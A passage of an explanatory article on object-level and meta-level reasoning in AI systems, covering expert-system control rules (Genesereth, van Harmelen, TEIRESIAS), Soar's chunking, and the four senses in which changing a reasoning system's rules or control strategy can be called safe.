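# Object-level and meta-level reasoning in AI systems, and when each can be changed safely

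## What the two levels are and what counts as a safe change

In artificial intelligence, object-level reasoning is reasoning about a subject outside the program, such as an infection, a circuit or a family tree. Meta-level reasoning is reasoning about the object-level reasoning itself. It determines which rule the program tries next and when the program stops trying. In a few systems, such as EURISKO in the 1980s, it also rewrites the rules. Genesereth (1983), in *An Overview of Meta-Level Architecture*, found a version of the idea in John McCarthy's work from 1959. By around 1980, the builders of expert systems, programs meant to match a specialist in one narrow field, had turned it into a working design. Language-model agents today have a similar division, in which a model works on a task and ordinary code around the model determines what goes into it, which tools it can call and when the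 run ends.

As long as nobody modifies the program, the division mostly just keeps it organized. It matters for safety once an engineer, or the program itself, starts making changes. A wrong fact and a wrong rule for using facts cause different kinds of damage, and a test that catches one can easily miss the other.

### Telling the levels apart

Genesereth distinguished the two levels by kind of action. When a program controls a robot arm, the arm's movements are "base-level" (his term for object-level) and all the planning is meta-level. In a database system, reading and writing records is base-level, while finding an efficient way to run a query is meta-level. He suggested picturing two agents, one that acts on the world and another that observes the first, works out its best next action and modifies the first agent to perform it.

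The picture helps, but it gets murky where knowledge about a subject includes knowledge about what to do first. Doctors know in which order to run tests, and that is medical knowledge. A sharper test comes from van Harmelen (1989), in *On the Efficiency of Meta-level Inference*: look at what the statement mentions. Control knowledge, which tells a system how to use what it knows, refers only to items of domain knowledge, such as facts and rules about the subject. It never refers to things in the domain. He gave two instructions that differ by a few words:

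- "use inexpensive blood-tests before expensive blood-tests"
- "use rules that mention inexpensive blood-tests before rules that mention expensive blood-tests"

The instruction about blood tests belongs to the object level, while the instruction about rules belongs to the meta level, even though those rules concern blood tests. Another variant, "use cheap rules before expensive rules", does not mention medicine and would work just as well in a program that diagnoses circuits. A meta-level rule can therefore be specific to one field or independent of any field. Knowledge at either level can be written as plain statements or as step-by-step instructions, so "meta-level" does not mean "procedural".

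Van Harmelen admitted that nobody had formally defined the distinction between the two levels. His test works cleanly only where a reader can tell the names of facts and rules from the names of things, which is one reason he wanted the two levels to use separate languages. A system that keeps its facts and instructions together in ordinary English doesn't mark the difference between these two kinds of names.

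He also warned against equating the meta level with control. A theory about another theory can speed up its reasoning, extend what it can derive, or merely describe it. For systems that change, it is more useful to define the meta level broadly, as the part of a system that refers to the object level and determines how the system uses or changes it.

### Explicit representation

Every reasoning program has some policy about which rule to apply first. Often the policy sits inside the interpreter, the program that carries out the rules, where users can't reach it. Van Harmelen counted knowledge as explicitly represented only if it can be inspected and modified, and modifying it affects what the system does. One version of Prolog, a language in which programs consist of logical facts and rules, let users read its central interpreter loop but not alter it, so he refused to call that loop explicit.

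Maes (1987), in *Concepts and Experiments in Computational Reflection*, calls the link between a representation and the thing it represents "causal connection". Her example is a program that stores the position of a robot arm. Pushing the arm changes the stored numbers, and the arm moves if a computation changes them. In her terminology, a reflective system has this two-way link to a representation of itself.

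Whether something is explicit depends on who is asking. Take a Prolog interpreter written in the language C. For somebody who writes Prolog programs, the C code is fixed machinery. For the engineer who maintains the interpreter, the same code is text to edit. So the question whether a system can change its own control strategy has no answer until one specifies who, or what, has write access. (An agent that can edit files on the machine it runs on may be closer to the maintainer's position than to the programmer's.)

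Opening the control strategy to inspection and change has clear benefits. Engineers can find and repair a fault in one module without touching the others, the same medical knowledge can be used for diagnosis and teaching, and the system can explain why it took one step rather than another. But the same access also allows changes that damage the parts it lets engineers repair.

### Inference rules, control strategy, evaluator

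Following Meltzer's 1971 analysis, van Harmelen split a theorem-proving program into an inference system and a search strategy. The inference system's rules define which conclusions the program may draw from which premises, and therefore everything it could ever derive. The search strategy determines which permitted steps the program takes, in what order, and when it stops.

Soundness and completeness, the two standard virtues of a logical system, can fail at either place. Write T for the set of statements that really follow from the premises, P for the set that the inference rules can prove, and G for the set that the program in fact generates under its strategy. Then:

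- the inference rules are sound if P lies within T (nothing provable fails to follow);
- the inference rules are complete if T lies within P (everything that follows is provable);
- the strategy is sound if G lies within P (the program generates nothing that the rules forbid);
- the strategy is complete if P lies within G (the program eventually generates everything provable).

Van Harmelen always wanted a control strategy to be sound, but not always complete, because the usual reason for having a strategy is to skip results that take too much computation.

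A program that proposes its own changes also needs an evaluator, which scores the changes and determines which ones stay. The evaluator may be a proof checker, a benchmark, a list of test questions or a human reviewer. His analysis leaves this part out. In the expert systems he studied, people judged the results, and if a first version performed badly, an engineer looked for the faulty module and altered it.

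### Ann, Bob and Cat

A system small enough to check by hand shows how changes at each place differ. It has two facts and two rules:

- parent(ann, bob)
- parent(bob, cat)
- R1: parent(x, y) implies ancestor(x, y)
- R2: ancestor(x, z) and parent(z, y) imply ancestor(x, y)

Three ancestor statements follow: Ann is an ancestor of Bob, Bob of Cat, and Ann of Cat. Suppose a user asks whether the last one, ancestor(ann, cat), is true, and the system uses depth-first backward chaining. The system starts from the question, looks for a rule whose conclusion matches it, turns that rule's conditions into new questions, and follows each option to its end before trying the next.

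When R1 comes first, the system looks for parent(ann, cat) and finds nothing. It then tries R2, which requires some z such that Ann is an ancestor of z and z is a parent of Cat. It tries R1 again for the ancestor part, finds parent(ann, bob), and sets z to Bob. The fact parent(bob, cat) completes the proof.

When R2 comes first, the system turns the question about Ann and Cat into a question about Ann and some z. It then applies R2 to that question and gets another about Ann and some other z, and so on, so it never reaches a fact. The same statements still follow from the premises, so P is unchanged, but G no longer contains any ancestor statement.

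In *Teaching Pure LP with Prolog and a Fair Search Rule*, Hermenegildo, Morales and Lopez-Garcia (2024) ran the same pair of rules on a slightly larger family. With the recursive rule first, standard Prolog hung without printing any answers. With the rules swapped, it printed all six correct answers and then hung. The program for Ann's family has the same hidden fault. If a user asks whether Cat is an ancestor of Ann, the system recurses forever, even with R1 first, when it should answer no.

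They showed several ways to fix this. Tabling, in which the system stores the goals and answers it has already met, produced the six answers and then stopped. Breadth-first search, which advances all branches in turn, will reach every answer, but it uses more time and memory and may keep running after the last one. A version of the recursive rule that looks up a parent before recursing also terminated. This last fix is unusual because it edits an object-level rule to solve a control problem. It works because the order of the text is part of Prolog's control strategy. The *Guide to Prolog Programming* similarly notes that swapping the two conditions of a recursive rule for descendants preserves its declarative meaning but changes its behaviour dramatically.

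If we instead leave the strategy unchanged and add a false fact, parent(bob, dan), the system wrongly concludes that Bob is an ancestor of Dan and that Ann is too. The error spreads only through the family rules, so any knowledge the system holds about infections is unaffected. The reasoning is still sound, because both conclusions follow from the premises, even though one premise is false.

Adding an inference rule has a very different effect. Suppose a new rule lets the system conclude P from "P implies Q" and Q. The system has already proved ancestor(ann, cat), so it can now apply R1 in reverse and wrongly conclude parent(ann, cat), when Ann is Cat's grandparent. This happens even though every fact and family rule is still correct. The new rule also applies outside the family rules, because it doesn't mention families. If the medical part of the system contains "measles implies fever",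 the system can now conclude that every patient with a fever has measles.

Changing the control strategy preserves soundness only if the architecture limits the strategy to choosing among steps that the inference rules already permit. Without that limit, a bad strategy can produce conclusions that don't follow, as well as waste time or lose answers. Van Harmelen's example was Socrates, a toolkit for building expert systems, whose users wrote their own control strategies. By altering one clause, a user could make the system accept a compound statement after proving only its left half. With that change, a system applying R2 would prove that Ann is an ancestor of some z, skip the parent condition, and conclude that Ann is an ancestor of everyone, including herself. Nothing in Socrates prevented this. Van Harmelen considered restricting users to a library of approved strategies, but thought it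 would severely limit the system's flexibility.

### Four senses of "safe"

A change can go wrong in these examples in four ways, and "safe" means something different for each.

*Soundness is kept.* The backwards rule and the shortcut in Socrates both fail this test. Logicians can prove things about this sense of safety, which makes it attractive, but it guarantees less than it seems to, since the false fact about Dan passes.

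*Termination and cost stay acceptable.* Putting R2 first fails here while leaving soundness untouched. "Acceptable" has to do some work in this definition, because, as Hermenegildo and colleagues tell their students, no general-purpose programming language or proof system can guarantee termination in all cases. A strategy can also terminate reliably and still be a bad bargain. Van Harmelen used a simple model of this. Suppose a system has two methods for a problem, x and y, with costs c and probabilities of success p, and tries the second only if the first fails. The expected cost of starting with x is

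c(x) + (1 − p(x)) · c(y),

and it pays to start with whichever method has the higher ratio of p to c. Say x costs 10 units and works half the time, while y costs 30 and works nine times in ten. Starting with x costs 25 units on average and starting with y costs 31. A system that picks at random pays 28, so knowing the right order saves 3 units. If the meta level spends more than 3 units on working out the order, the system would have done better to toss a coin. Genesereth was more hopeful, since good control can sometimes save an exponential amount of work, but he too granted that reasoning at the meta level can cost at least as much as reasoning about the subject.

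*The system still serves its intended purpose.* Deleting R2 leaves a system that is sound and always halts, but it answers no when asked whether Ann is an ancestor of Cat. That might be fine for a register of parents, but it is useless to a family historian. The false fact about Dan also fails in this sense. Logic cannot settle such cases because the purpose is not in the rules. Somebody has to supply it, usually through the evaluator, and it is easy to make an evaluator too weak. Suppose the evaluator checks only whether the system proves ancestor(ann, cat) within a second. It rejects the version with R2 first. It accepts the false fact, and also the backwards rule if the system tries that rule last, because both changes keep the true answer and add false ones. To catch them, the evaluator needs questions whose right answer is no. The depth-first version never halts on those questions, so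 poor termination also weakens the test for everything else. A time limit does not help much, because a system that has run out of time has not answered no.

*People can notice a bad change and undo it.* The hang is the mildest failure in the example by this measure, though it looks the worst, because people notice it at once and can restore the system completely by swapping two rules back. The backwards rule is harder to notice. If the system stores its conclusions as it goes, it adds parent(ann, cat) to the facts in the same form as the entries that a person typed in. Deleting the rule does not delete this entry, and the system keeps using R1 to draw conclusions from it. To undo the damage fully, people need either a record of where each statement came from or a copy of the whole knowledge base from before the change.

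### The regress of levels

If the meta level can be wrong, an obvious remedy is to add another level to supervise it. TEIRESIAS, an early rule-based system by Randall Davis, shows how this can require still more levels. When several object-level rules matched a situation, its meta-rules discarded some and ordered the rest. Several meta-rules could also match at once, so the system needed a further level to choose among them. As van Harmelen describes it, Davis allowed any number of levels. The system stopped moving up when only one rule applied or there were no more levels.

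Maes found the same structure in programming languages whose interpreter is written in the language itself. That interpreter needs another interpreter to run it, and so on, so in principle there is an infinite tower of interpreters. Language designers end the tower with a second interpreter, written in a different language, which runs the first and has to produce the same behaviour.

Suppose a system may modify its evaluator, and a second evaluator scores those modifications. Nothing in the system scores the second evaluator's own standard. A third evaluator could score it, but the third's standard would then be unchecked, and the system would have more overhead. Some part of the system therefore has to run unchecked. Designers can make that part a protected core, code that the rest of the system can use but cannot modify. This ends the regress, but any mistake in the core stays there until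 a person outside the system finds it.

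## Control rules kept apart from domain facts in expert systems

Genesereth's 1983 architecture ends the regress with a very small core, a short loop in the programming language Lisp. Nearly everything else about control is written as separate logical statements, which a user can add or delete one at a time without changing the facts about the subject. Genesereth built it with MRS, a system that stores knowledge in a form close to standard predicate logic. Programmers found control hard to specify all at once, so he let them start with a plain logic program that searched a great deal and add control statements until it searched little or not at all.

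### The scheduler and its axioms

The loop, which he named the scheduler, works on tasks. A task is one occurrence of an action, so printing a file twice makes two tasks. On each pass the scheduler does four things:

1. It reads the current time from its database and replaces it with the next time.
2. It looks for a task z for which it can prove RECOMMENDED(z).
3. It runs that task.
4. It records EXECUTED(z) and goes back to the first step.

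Only the second step uses the meta level, so a control axiom has no effect unless it helps prove, directly or through other axioms, that some task is recommended.

The first axioms define which tasks are applicable. If the program is trying to prove q and its database contains the rule "p implies q", backward chaining on that rule is applicable. Asking the user is applicable if q is something a user could know. The simplest program recommends every applicable task. A more selective one uses an axiom that Genesereth labelled B1, under which a task is recommended if it is applicable and no other applicable task ranks above it. Further axioms define the ranking. One ranks backward chaining above asking the user, so the program tries all its own rules first, and another ranks more certain rules above less certain ones. If several tasks are still recommended, the scheduler can choose any of them.

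To describe search order, he gave the original goal a depth of 0 and made each subgoal one level deeper than the goal that produced it. Two alternative axioms then share a single condition:

- B7: if the goal of task k1 is deeper than the goal of task k2, then k1 outranks k2
- B8: if the goal of task k1 is deeper than the goal of task k2, then k2 outranks k1

B7 produces depth-first search and B8 produces breadth-first search. A user can switch between them by swapping two symbols in one axiom, without changing the domain facts or what follows from them. Such a swap can fix an ancestor program that hangs because its recursive rule comes first.

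The separation doesn't make such edits foolproof, though. Suppose the user adds B8 and forgets to delete B7. Of any two tasks at different depths, each now outranks the other, so B1 recommends neither, and the program can stall with useful work still on its list. Nothing false has entered the database, and each axiom is reasonable on its own. B8 also has a problem by itself. A shallow task that stays applicable after it has run will win again on the next pass, and the next. The remedy is to stop counting a task as applicable once it has run. (Genesereth offered his examples as suggestive, not complete.)

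The stall happens because B1 depends on an absence. In a monotonic logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion. B1 is nonmonotonic, since adding a statement about ranking can remove a recommendation the program would otherwise have made. The control layer can therefore be nonmonotonic even when every rule about the subject is monotonic, so engineers can't assume that adding a control axiom won't change the effects of the others.

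The scheduler also needs correct information about the state of the object level. Genesereth described three ways to supply it. The meta level can keep a model of the object-level program and update it after each action, which requires the programmer to specify what every action changes and what it leaves unchanged. The meta level can instead inspect the object-level database when needed. Or the programmer can modify the object-level actions so that they report their own effects. If this information is out of date, even correct axioms will recommend the wrong tasks.

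Genesereth's best example of the method in use was DART, a program that diagnosed faults in computer hardware. Its builders first wrote down facts about digital circuits, such as the behaviour of an "and" gate, and applied a general inference procedure to them. They then added control axioms for efficiency, and finally compiled many of those axioms into the inference procedure, partly by hand. Genesereth reported that programs built this way were easier to write and modify, but he gave no measurements.

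The MRS manual went further and claimed that the system was completely modifiable because its procedures were ordinary Lisp subroutines. Van Harmelen objected that changing them meant editing the implementation, whereas users can change explicit control in the system's own representation language, as with B7 and B8.

### Advice about rules in TEIRESIAS

*Meta-Rules* (Davis, 1980) addresses a different problem, which Davis called saturation. As a knowledge base grows, so many rules may apply to one goal that trying them all becomes unrealistic. Davis developed the meta-rules of TEIRESIAS in the setting of MYCIN, an expert system for diagnosing infections, but recast the examples as investment advice for his readers' sake.

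Rule 27, an object-level rule, recommends shares in a utility company with a strength of 0.7 if the investment is long-term, the client wants low risk and a recession is coming. Under one meta-rule, if the index of leading economic indicators has risen for several months, rules whose conditions mention a coming recession, such as Rule 27, are probably (0.7) not useful. Under a second meta-rule, if the client is over 60, rules that mention low risk should very likely (0.8) come before rules that mention high risk.

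To choose a stock, the system first collects every rule that could name one. It then runs the meta-rules attached to that goal, using the same inference engine it uses for investments. The meta-rules' conclusions determine the order of the list, and the system deletes a rule only if they establish with certainty that it is useless. A conclusion with a strength of 0.7 can move Rule 27 towards the end of the list but cannot remove it. Because meta-rules are attached to particular goals, they add no computation while the system works on other goals.

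Davis distinguished a rule's usefulness from its validity. His medical example was acute intermittent porphyria, a rare metabolic disorder that can cause sudden abdominal pain. It is so unlikely in a ten-year-old, and takes so much work to diagnose, that a doctor will check for appendicitis first. If a programmer tried to encode this by adding an age condition to the porphyria rule, the rule would become a false claim about the disease, and the program could never diagnose porphyria in a child. A meta-rule with the same advice would only delay the diagnosis.

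The meta-rules select object-level rules by examining their source code, so nobody has to maintain a list of rule numbers, and the existing advice will automatically apply to a rule about recessions that an engineer adds next year. In the simpler of the two versions that Davis implemented, however, the test looks for the attribute "recession on the way" and ignores whether the rule requires it to be true or false. A rule that recommends airline shares when no recession is coming would therefore move down the list during a boom, when it was most relevant.

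Even so, Davis made a good case for writing the advice down. Many programs controlled order by giving processes numerical priorities. A programmer who wanted the processes in group A to run before those in group B might give them priorities of 6 and 5. If somebody later lowered group A's priority below 5 for an unrelated reason, the order would reverse, and there would be no record of why it mattered. A meta-rule records both the order and the reason for it.

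Over the whole project, Davis and his colleagues fully specified only about a dozen meta-rules, because MYCIN was still small enough to try every relevant rule. Davis conceded that the mechanism had something of "a solution looking for a problem". TEIRESIAS also allowed meta-rules about meta-rules, but nobody found a use for one, and the program didn't check whether the meta-rules gave contradictory advice about the order in which to try rules.

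### Where the activity takes place

Van Harmelen sorted systems like these by their "locus of action", meaning whether computation happens mostly at the object level, mostly at the meta level, or at both in turn. He also recorded whether each architecture forced its control strategies to be sound.

| Type | How control works | Examples | Soundness enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object-level inference | One interpreter runs a fixed cycle and takes account of control statements at certain points | GOLUX, a theorem prover; Gallaire and Lasserre's Prolog | GOLUX yes, the Prolog system no |
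| Mixed: reflect-and-act | The object level lists the possible steps and the meta level picks one, every time | TEIRESIAS; BB1 | Yes |
| Mixed: crisis management | The meta level steps in only when the object level is stuck | PDP-0, a model of novices solving physics problems | Not known |
| Mixed: subtask management | The meta level sets a subtask and waits for the result | NEOMYCIN, a successor to MYCIN; Genesereth's architecture | Yes |
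| Meta-level inference | The meta level contains a full description of the object level and simulates it | PRESS, an algebra program; Socrates | No |

In each mixed type, part of the reasoning is outside the meta level's control. In reflect-and-act systems, the meta level controls only the choice among competing rules. In subtask management, it does not control what happens inside a subtask once it has handed the subtask over. A crisis manager can imitate a reflect-and-act system with less overhead by treating "more than one rule applies" as a crisis, but its main search also stays at the object level.

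PRESS, which has a fully meta-level design, solves an equation by proving statements about it, for example that x occurs exactly once on the left-hand side. It then finds the position of x and isolates it, producing the solution as a by-product of the proof. Searching among descriptions of equations involves fewer branches than searching among algebraic steps, and most wrong branches end quickly.

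Van Harmelen preferred meta-level inference, with separate languages for the two levels, because it allows every part of the strategy to be changed. But in his own comparison, none of the five systems he placed in this class enforced soundness, while TEIRESIAS, BB1, NEOMYCIN and Genesereth's architecture all did. In Socrates, a user could make half a proof count as a whole one, which shows the risk of letting the meta level define what counts as a step.

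Among the systems van Harmelen rated, only Gallaire and Lasserre's Prolog also preserved completeness, and only if users avoided a feature that removes alternatives while the program runs. Its other control statements only reordered rules and goals. Van Harmelen borrowed the term "positive heuristic" for such advice, which prefers some computations but forbids none. He held that a system limited to this kind of advice is automatically complete. That is true if the search is finite or the strategy eventually gives every branch a turn, but not in general. In the ancestor program, for example, putting the recursive rule first forbids nothing, yet the depth-first search never reaches an answer.

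### When reordering and pruning are safe

If a system only draws conclusions and uses a monotonic logic, reordering its permitted steps cannot lead it from true premises to a false conclusion. Pruning steps can make it miss true conclusions but cannot add false ones.

This guarantee breaks down when a system draws conclusions from its own failure to prove something. Programmers call this negation as failure, and default rules work in much the same way. Suppose a program has two correct rules. One is "give penicillin unless the patient is allergic to it", and the other infers an allergy from reactions recorded in old hospital notes. Searching the notes is slow and rarely finds anything, so an engineer changes only the control strategy, making the program skip the second rule. For a patient whose notes do record a reaction, the program now fails to prove an allergy, concludes that there is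 none, and recommends penicillin.

Reordering can do the same damage if the program has a time limit. Suppose it moves the search of the notes to the end of its list, runs out of time, and treats "not found yet" as "not true". A safer program would distinguish among "proved", "disproved" and "unfinished". Before accepting a change to control, an engineer needs to know whether any rule relies on the absence of a conclusion and, if so, whether the change could make that conclusion harder to reach.

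Systems that weigh evidence are vulnerable too. MYCIN's rules were inexact, so it normally ran every rule for a goal and combined their strengths. In the investment version, deleting Rule 27 removes support for the utility company, so a different stock may rank first. The program would then give the client the wrong advice, with no sign that evidence is missing.

Some steps also act on the world. Genesereth showed how to specify a program that builds a tower of three blocks by putting B on C and then A on B. If a new control axiom reverses the two steps, the robot arm has to pick up B with A already on it, which ruins the tower. The same edit would be harmless if the steps were two inferences. Even in an expert system that only gives advice, the order of tasks determines which questions the user has to answer.

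### The price of a meta level

A strategy that somebody can inspect and edit has to be interpreted while the program runs, and this takes time. Van Harmelen's model of two problem-solving methods shows how quickly the gain can disappear. In the earlier example, knowing the right order saved 3 units of cost compared with picking at random. That assumed a meta level which is always right. If it picks the right order with probability q and spends m units on doing so, the net saving is

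3 · (2q − 1) − m.

A meta level that is right three times in four saves only 1.5 units before subtracting the effort it uses. Extra effort should raise q, but with diminishing returns. Van Harmelen illustrated this with the curve q = 1 − ½e^(−m), which starts at ½ and approaches 1. With these numbers, the net saving is greatest, at 0.9 units, when the meta level uses about 1.1 units and makes the right choice five times in six. Beyond about 2.8 units, the system would do better with no meta level at all. He stressed that the exact curve was arbitrary. The important feature is that the net saving rises to a peak and then declines.

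The saving also depends on how good the programmer's guess was. If a fixed order is already right for 80% of problems, the average effort without a meta level falls from 28 units to 26.2, and even a perfect meta level that required no effort could save no more than 1.2. Harder choices between methods reduce the saving, since the meta level then needs more effort to reach the same accuracy.

Van Harmelen then measured the overhead. He ran a standard test program, which reverses a list of 30 elements by a slow method, in three ways. First, Prolog ran the program directly. Next, an interpreter written in Prolog ran it, using the same language for both levels. Finally, an interpreter with separate languages for the two levels ran it. All three followed an identical search strategy, so the meta level had no chance to save anything and the figures show pure cost. He counted logical inferences per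 second, roughly the number of successful rule applications:

| Prolog system | Direct | Interpreter, one language | Interpreter, two languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh | 7,500 | 311 | 0.7 |
| Quintus | 20,000 | 850 | 2 |
| BIMProlog | 17,000 | 326 | 1.6 |

The one-language interpreter ran 24 to 52 times slower than Prolog. The two-language interpreter, which van Harmelen favoured for its clarity, ran about 10,000 times slower. It couldn't use Prolog's built-in handling of variables and had to track every substitution itself, so it also slowed further as the lists grew. He acknowledged that this was an extreme version. When he treated the basic operations as built in, a rough count for a simpler program gave an overhead of about a factor of ten, although he considered that estimate too simple.

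A better strategy can make up for the interpreter's overhead, but only if it greatly reduces search. Van Harmelen described experiments by Owen, who wrote a specialised one-language interpreter for reasoning about the structure of proteins. It cut the number of object-level inferences by a factor of more than 300, but the program ran only twice as fast. Lowe tried Owen's interpreters on electronic circuits and found one combination that gave a net gain, on a circuit for adding numbers, where ordering the goals dynamically made the work grow linearly instead of exponentially.

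The standard remedy is partial evaluation. An interpreter takes two inputs, a program and a question. If the program is known in advance, a specialiser can do all the interpreter's work that doesn't depend on the question. This produces a new program with the strategy built in and one less layer of interpretation. Van Harmelen found the technique useful but limited, because often too little is known before the question arrives, and some object-level programs change while they run.

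Partial evaluation loses some of the benefit of separating control rules from domain facts. A user can still read control axiom B8 in the original text, but editing it has no effect on the running program until somebody runs the specialiser again. Similarly, if a doctor corrects a domain rule about allergies, the specialised program may keep using the old one. Genesereth suggested a compromise in which a compiler turns most of a program into ordinary code but leaves a few "hooks", points at which the program still consults the meta level. Those points remain open to change, but the designer has to guess in advance which ones will matter.

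### Deciding whether to think further

Van Harmelen's model concerns the choice between whole methods. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald put a value on a single computation, which they define as the expected value of the best action after the computation, minus the value of the action that looks best now, minus the value lost by computing.

Suppose a system values action A at 10 and action B at 8. For a cost of 0.5 it can examine B more closely. With probability 0.25 it will find that B is really worth 14, and otherwise that B is worth 6. If B turns out to be worth 14, the system switches to B, and if not, it stays with A. The expected value of the best action after computing is

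0.25 · 14 + 0.75 · 10 = 11.

Subtracting the current 10 and the 0.5 penalty for computing leaves a net value of 0.5, so the computation is worth doing. Information has value here only if it might change the choice. If the result had been certain to put B at either 9 or 7, the system would have chosen A anyway and lost 0.5 by computing.

Working out these probabilities also adds overhead, so in practice a system has to use quick estimates to decide which checks to skip. In the penicillin program, suppose that penicillin is worth 10 to a patient who tolerates it and −100 to one who is allergic, that one patient in a hundred is allergic, and that a second drug is worth 8 to everyone. Without a check, penicillin has an expected value of 8.9, so the program prescribes it. A check that always reveals an allergy raises the expected value of the best choice to 9.98. If performing the check counts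 as a loss of 0.5, its net value is 0.58 and the program performs it. Now suppose the evaluator scores an allergic reaction as 0 instead of −100. The check then adds only 0.08 before the loss is subtracted, so the program skips it. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but the evaluator's error causes the control strategy to leave out a check it should include.

Language models that write out their reasoning before answering face the same choice between continuing and stopping, and their developers can train a stopping rule instead of writing one. For example, a training scheme might award 1 point for a correct answer and deduct 0.0001 points for each token (a word or part of a word) that the model writes. Another 2,000 tokens would lower the score by 0.2 points, so they would be worthwhile only if they raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 20 percentage points. With a penalty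 one-tenth as large, the threshold would be 2 percentage points. If the scheme rewards only the final answer, a check that catches a rare but serious error adds little more to the score than one that catches a trivial error, so training may teach the model to skip both.

A stopping rule learned in this way isn't explicit in van Harmelen's sense. No line of text contains it, and an engineer can't reverse it by swapping two symbols. The developer can change the penalty and retrain the model, but retraining adjusts the same weights that hold the model's knowledge of medicine or circuits. A change meant only for the control strategy may also alter the domain knowledge.

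## Soar, which learns new rules on a fixed architecture

Soar also learns its control knowledge, but stores much of it as separate if-then rules that an engineer can read one at a time. John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom created it in the early 1980s as a general architecture for AI agents. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes fixed building blocks, written in C and C++, that people have used to build robots, game characters and agents for large simulations. Everything specific to a task is in the agent's rules and memories. An agent can add rules while it runs but cannot alter the code that runs them. Soar therefore has a protected core by design, whereas EURISKO's author added one only after a failure.

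### The decision cycle

Soar organizes behaviour around operators. An operator can be an internal action, such as adding two numbers, or an external one, such as driving a robot forward. Many rule-based systems choose one rule at a time and fire it. In Soar, all rules whose conditions match fire in parallel, and the system chooses among operators instead. Each cycle has five phases:

1. Input: perceptions and retrieved memories enter working memory, which holds the agent's current situation.
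2. Elaboration: rules work out further facts, propose operators and state preferences among them, until no more rules fire.
3. Selection: a fixed decision procedure reads the preferences and picks one operator.
4. Application: rules for that operator carry it out.
5. Output: commands go to the motors or other modules.

A preference can rank one operator above another, mark an operator as the best or worst available, or reject it. It can also be a number that estimates future reward. The decision procedure applies the preferences as a series of filters. It removes rejected operators before comparing the rest, and it uses the numbers last.

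This order matters for safety because reinforcement learning adjusts only the numbers. As Laird points out, learned values affect a choice only when the other preferences don't settle it. If an engineer writes a rule that rejects any move into an obstacle, Soar won't choose that move, however high its learned value.

### From a tie to a new rule

Suppose a robot in an office has to reach the laboratory. It can leave through the hall or the courtyard. On the map in its working memory, the hall is one door from the laboratory and the courtyard is two doors away. A proposal rule fires twice, creating the operators go-hall and go-courtyard. If no rule creates a preference between them, the decision procedure can't choose, and Soar reaches a kind of impasse called a tie. Impasses also arise when preferences conflict, when no rule proposes an operator, or when the same operator stays selected because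 the agent lacks the rules to carry it out.

Soar responds by creating a substate, a separate working area for reasoning about the unresolved choice. The substate lists the tied operators and has access to everything in the original state. Soar can select operators within the substate, but the substate has no direct connection to the motors, so the robot can simulate a move without making it.

The substate uses the same rule memory and decision procedure as ordinary behaviour, with no separate module for meta-level reasoning. Among van Harmelen's types, Soar is closest to crisis management, since it reasons about its choice only when it reaches an impasse. The substate can reach an impasse too, which creates another substate below it. If time is short, the agent can choose at random instead.

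Say two rules do the work in the robot's substate:

- S1: if a move leads to a place with a wet floor, mark the move as risky
- S2: if one move leads closer to the goal than another, and has no risky mark, it is better than the other

The floors are dry, so S1 doesn't fire. S2 adds the preference "go-hall is better than go-courtyard" to the original state. The decision procedure can now select go-hall, and Soar deletes the substate.

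Meanwhile, the new preference has triggered chunking, Soar's method for learning rules. Chunking traces back through the rules that produced the preference and collects the conditions that tested the original state. It replaces particular places with variables wherever the reasoning did not depend on them. The resulting rule, called a chunk, is roughly this:

- if the goal is to reach g, and two proposed moves lead to x and y, and the map puts x closer to g than y, then the move to x is better than the move to y

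Soar adds the chunk to its rules immediately. When a similar choice comes up, the chunk fires in the elaboration phase and no impasse occurs. *Chunking in Soar* (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1985) reported that chunking could acquire both search-control rules like this one and rules for carrying out operators.

### What the agent can change

| Part | Can it change while the agent runs? |
|---|---|
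| Rules that propose, evaluate and apply operators | Yes, chunking adds new ones |
| Numeric preferences | Yes, reinforcement learning adjusts them |
| Facts and memories of past episodes | Yes, the agent stores facts deliberately and Soar records episodes automatically |
| Learning rate and discount rate for reinforcement learning | No, they are set when the agent starts |
| The decision procedure, the creation of substates and the chunking mechanism | No |

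Ordinary rules, not the fixed architecture, compute the reward for reinforcement learning, for example by creating a positive reward when the robot has picked up an object. These rules are therefore in the same memory where chunking adds new ones, and an error in them can train the agent towards the wrong behaviour even when the architecture works perfectly.

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), which uses Soar as a model for agents built on language models, describes an agent that writes new rules as "effectively updating its source code". This is a fair description of the agent's rules, but the agent cannot change the C and C++ code underneath. The engineers who maintain Soar can change that code and have completely reimplemented chunking.

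### How correct reasoning produces a wrong rule

The robot's chunk is faulty because it doesn't test whether the hall floor is wet. S2 tested for the absence of a risky mark in the substate, but chunking has no general way to determine why something is absent, so it left that test out. If the hall floor is wet tomorrow, the original rules will mark go-hall as risky and leave the choice open for further reasoning, but the chunk will send the robot into the hall. This can happen even though every rule that a person wrote is still correct and the architecture has not changed.

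*Procedural Knowledge Learning*, a chapter of the Soar manual, defines a chunk as correct only if Soar would get exactly the same results by reasoning in a substate without it. A rule is overgeneral if it can apply in situations where the original reasoning would never have occurred. The designer can prevent the wet-floor error by making S2 test the original state for a wet floor directly, because chunking can include a test for absence there.

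Another cause is search control, which in some agents affects the answer. Preferences inside a substate were traditionally assumed only to make the search faster, so it was considered safe to leave their reasons out of chunks. Suppose an operator reports that no route exists, and its designer has given it a "worst" preference so that it runs only after every route has failed. The report is correct because of this order, so a chunk that omits the order can make the agent report that no route exists before it has tried any. Soar can trace the relevant preferences and add their reasons to the chunk, but this setting is off by default because it slows the system down.

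Long-term memory causes a similar problem. If the robot recalls its map directly into the substate, chunking treats the map as local and doesn't make it a condition of the new rule. If someone later corrects the stored map, the rule keeps producing the old decision. Designers sometimes use this to teach an agent, which stores an instruction, recalls it in a substate and learns a rule that no longer needs the instruction. The manual warns that overgeneral rules are very easy to learn this way, unless the substate's rules also test the matching parts of the original state.

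A chunk can be incorrect without being overgeneral. Suppose several doors are open, and the substate records the single fact "a door is open", which produces one announcement. The chunk tests for the doors themselves, so it fires once for each open door and produces several announcements.

Overgeneral chunks are harder to recover from than overly specific ones. If a chunk is too specific, it doesn't fire in a new situation, so the agent reaches an impasse, reasons again and can learn another rule. An overgeneral chunk does fire, which prevents the impasse that would have made the agent reconsider. The agent can also learn new chunks from reasoning that used the faulty one, so deleting the first bad rule may leave others that depend on the same missing condition.

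### What chunking checks now

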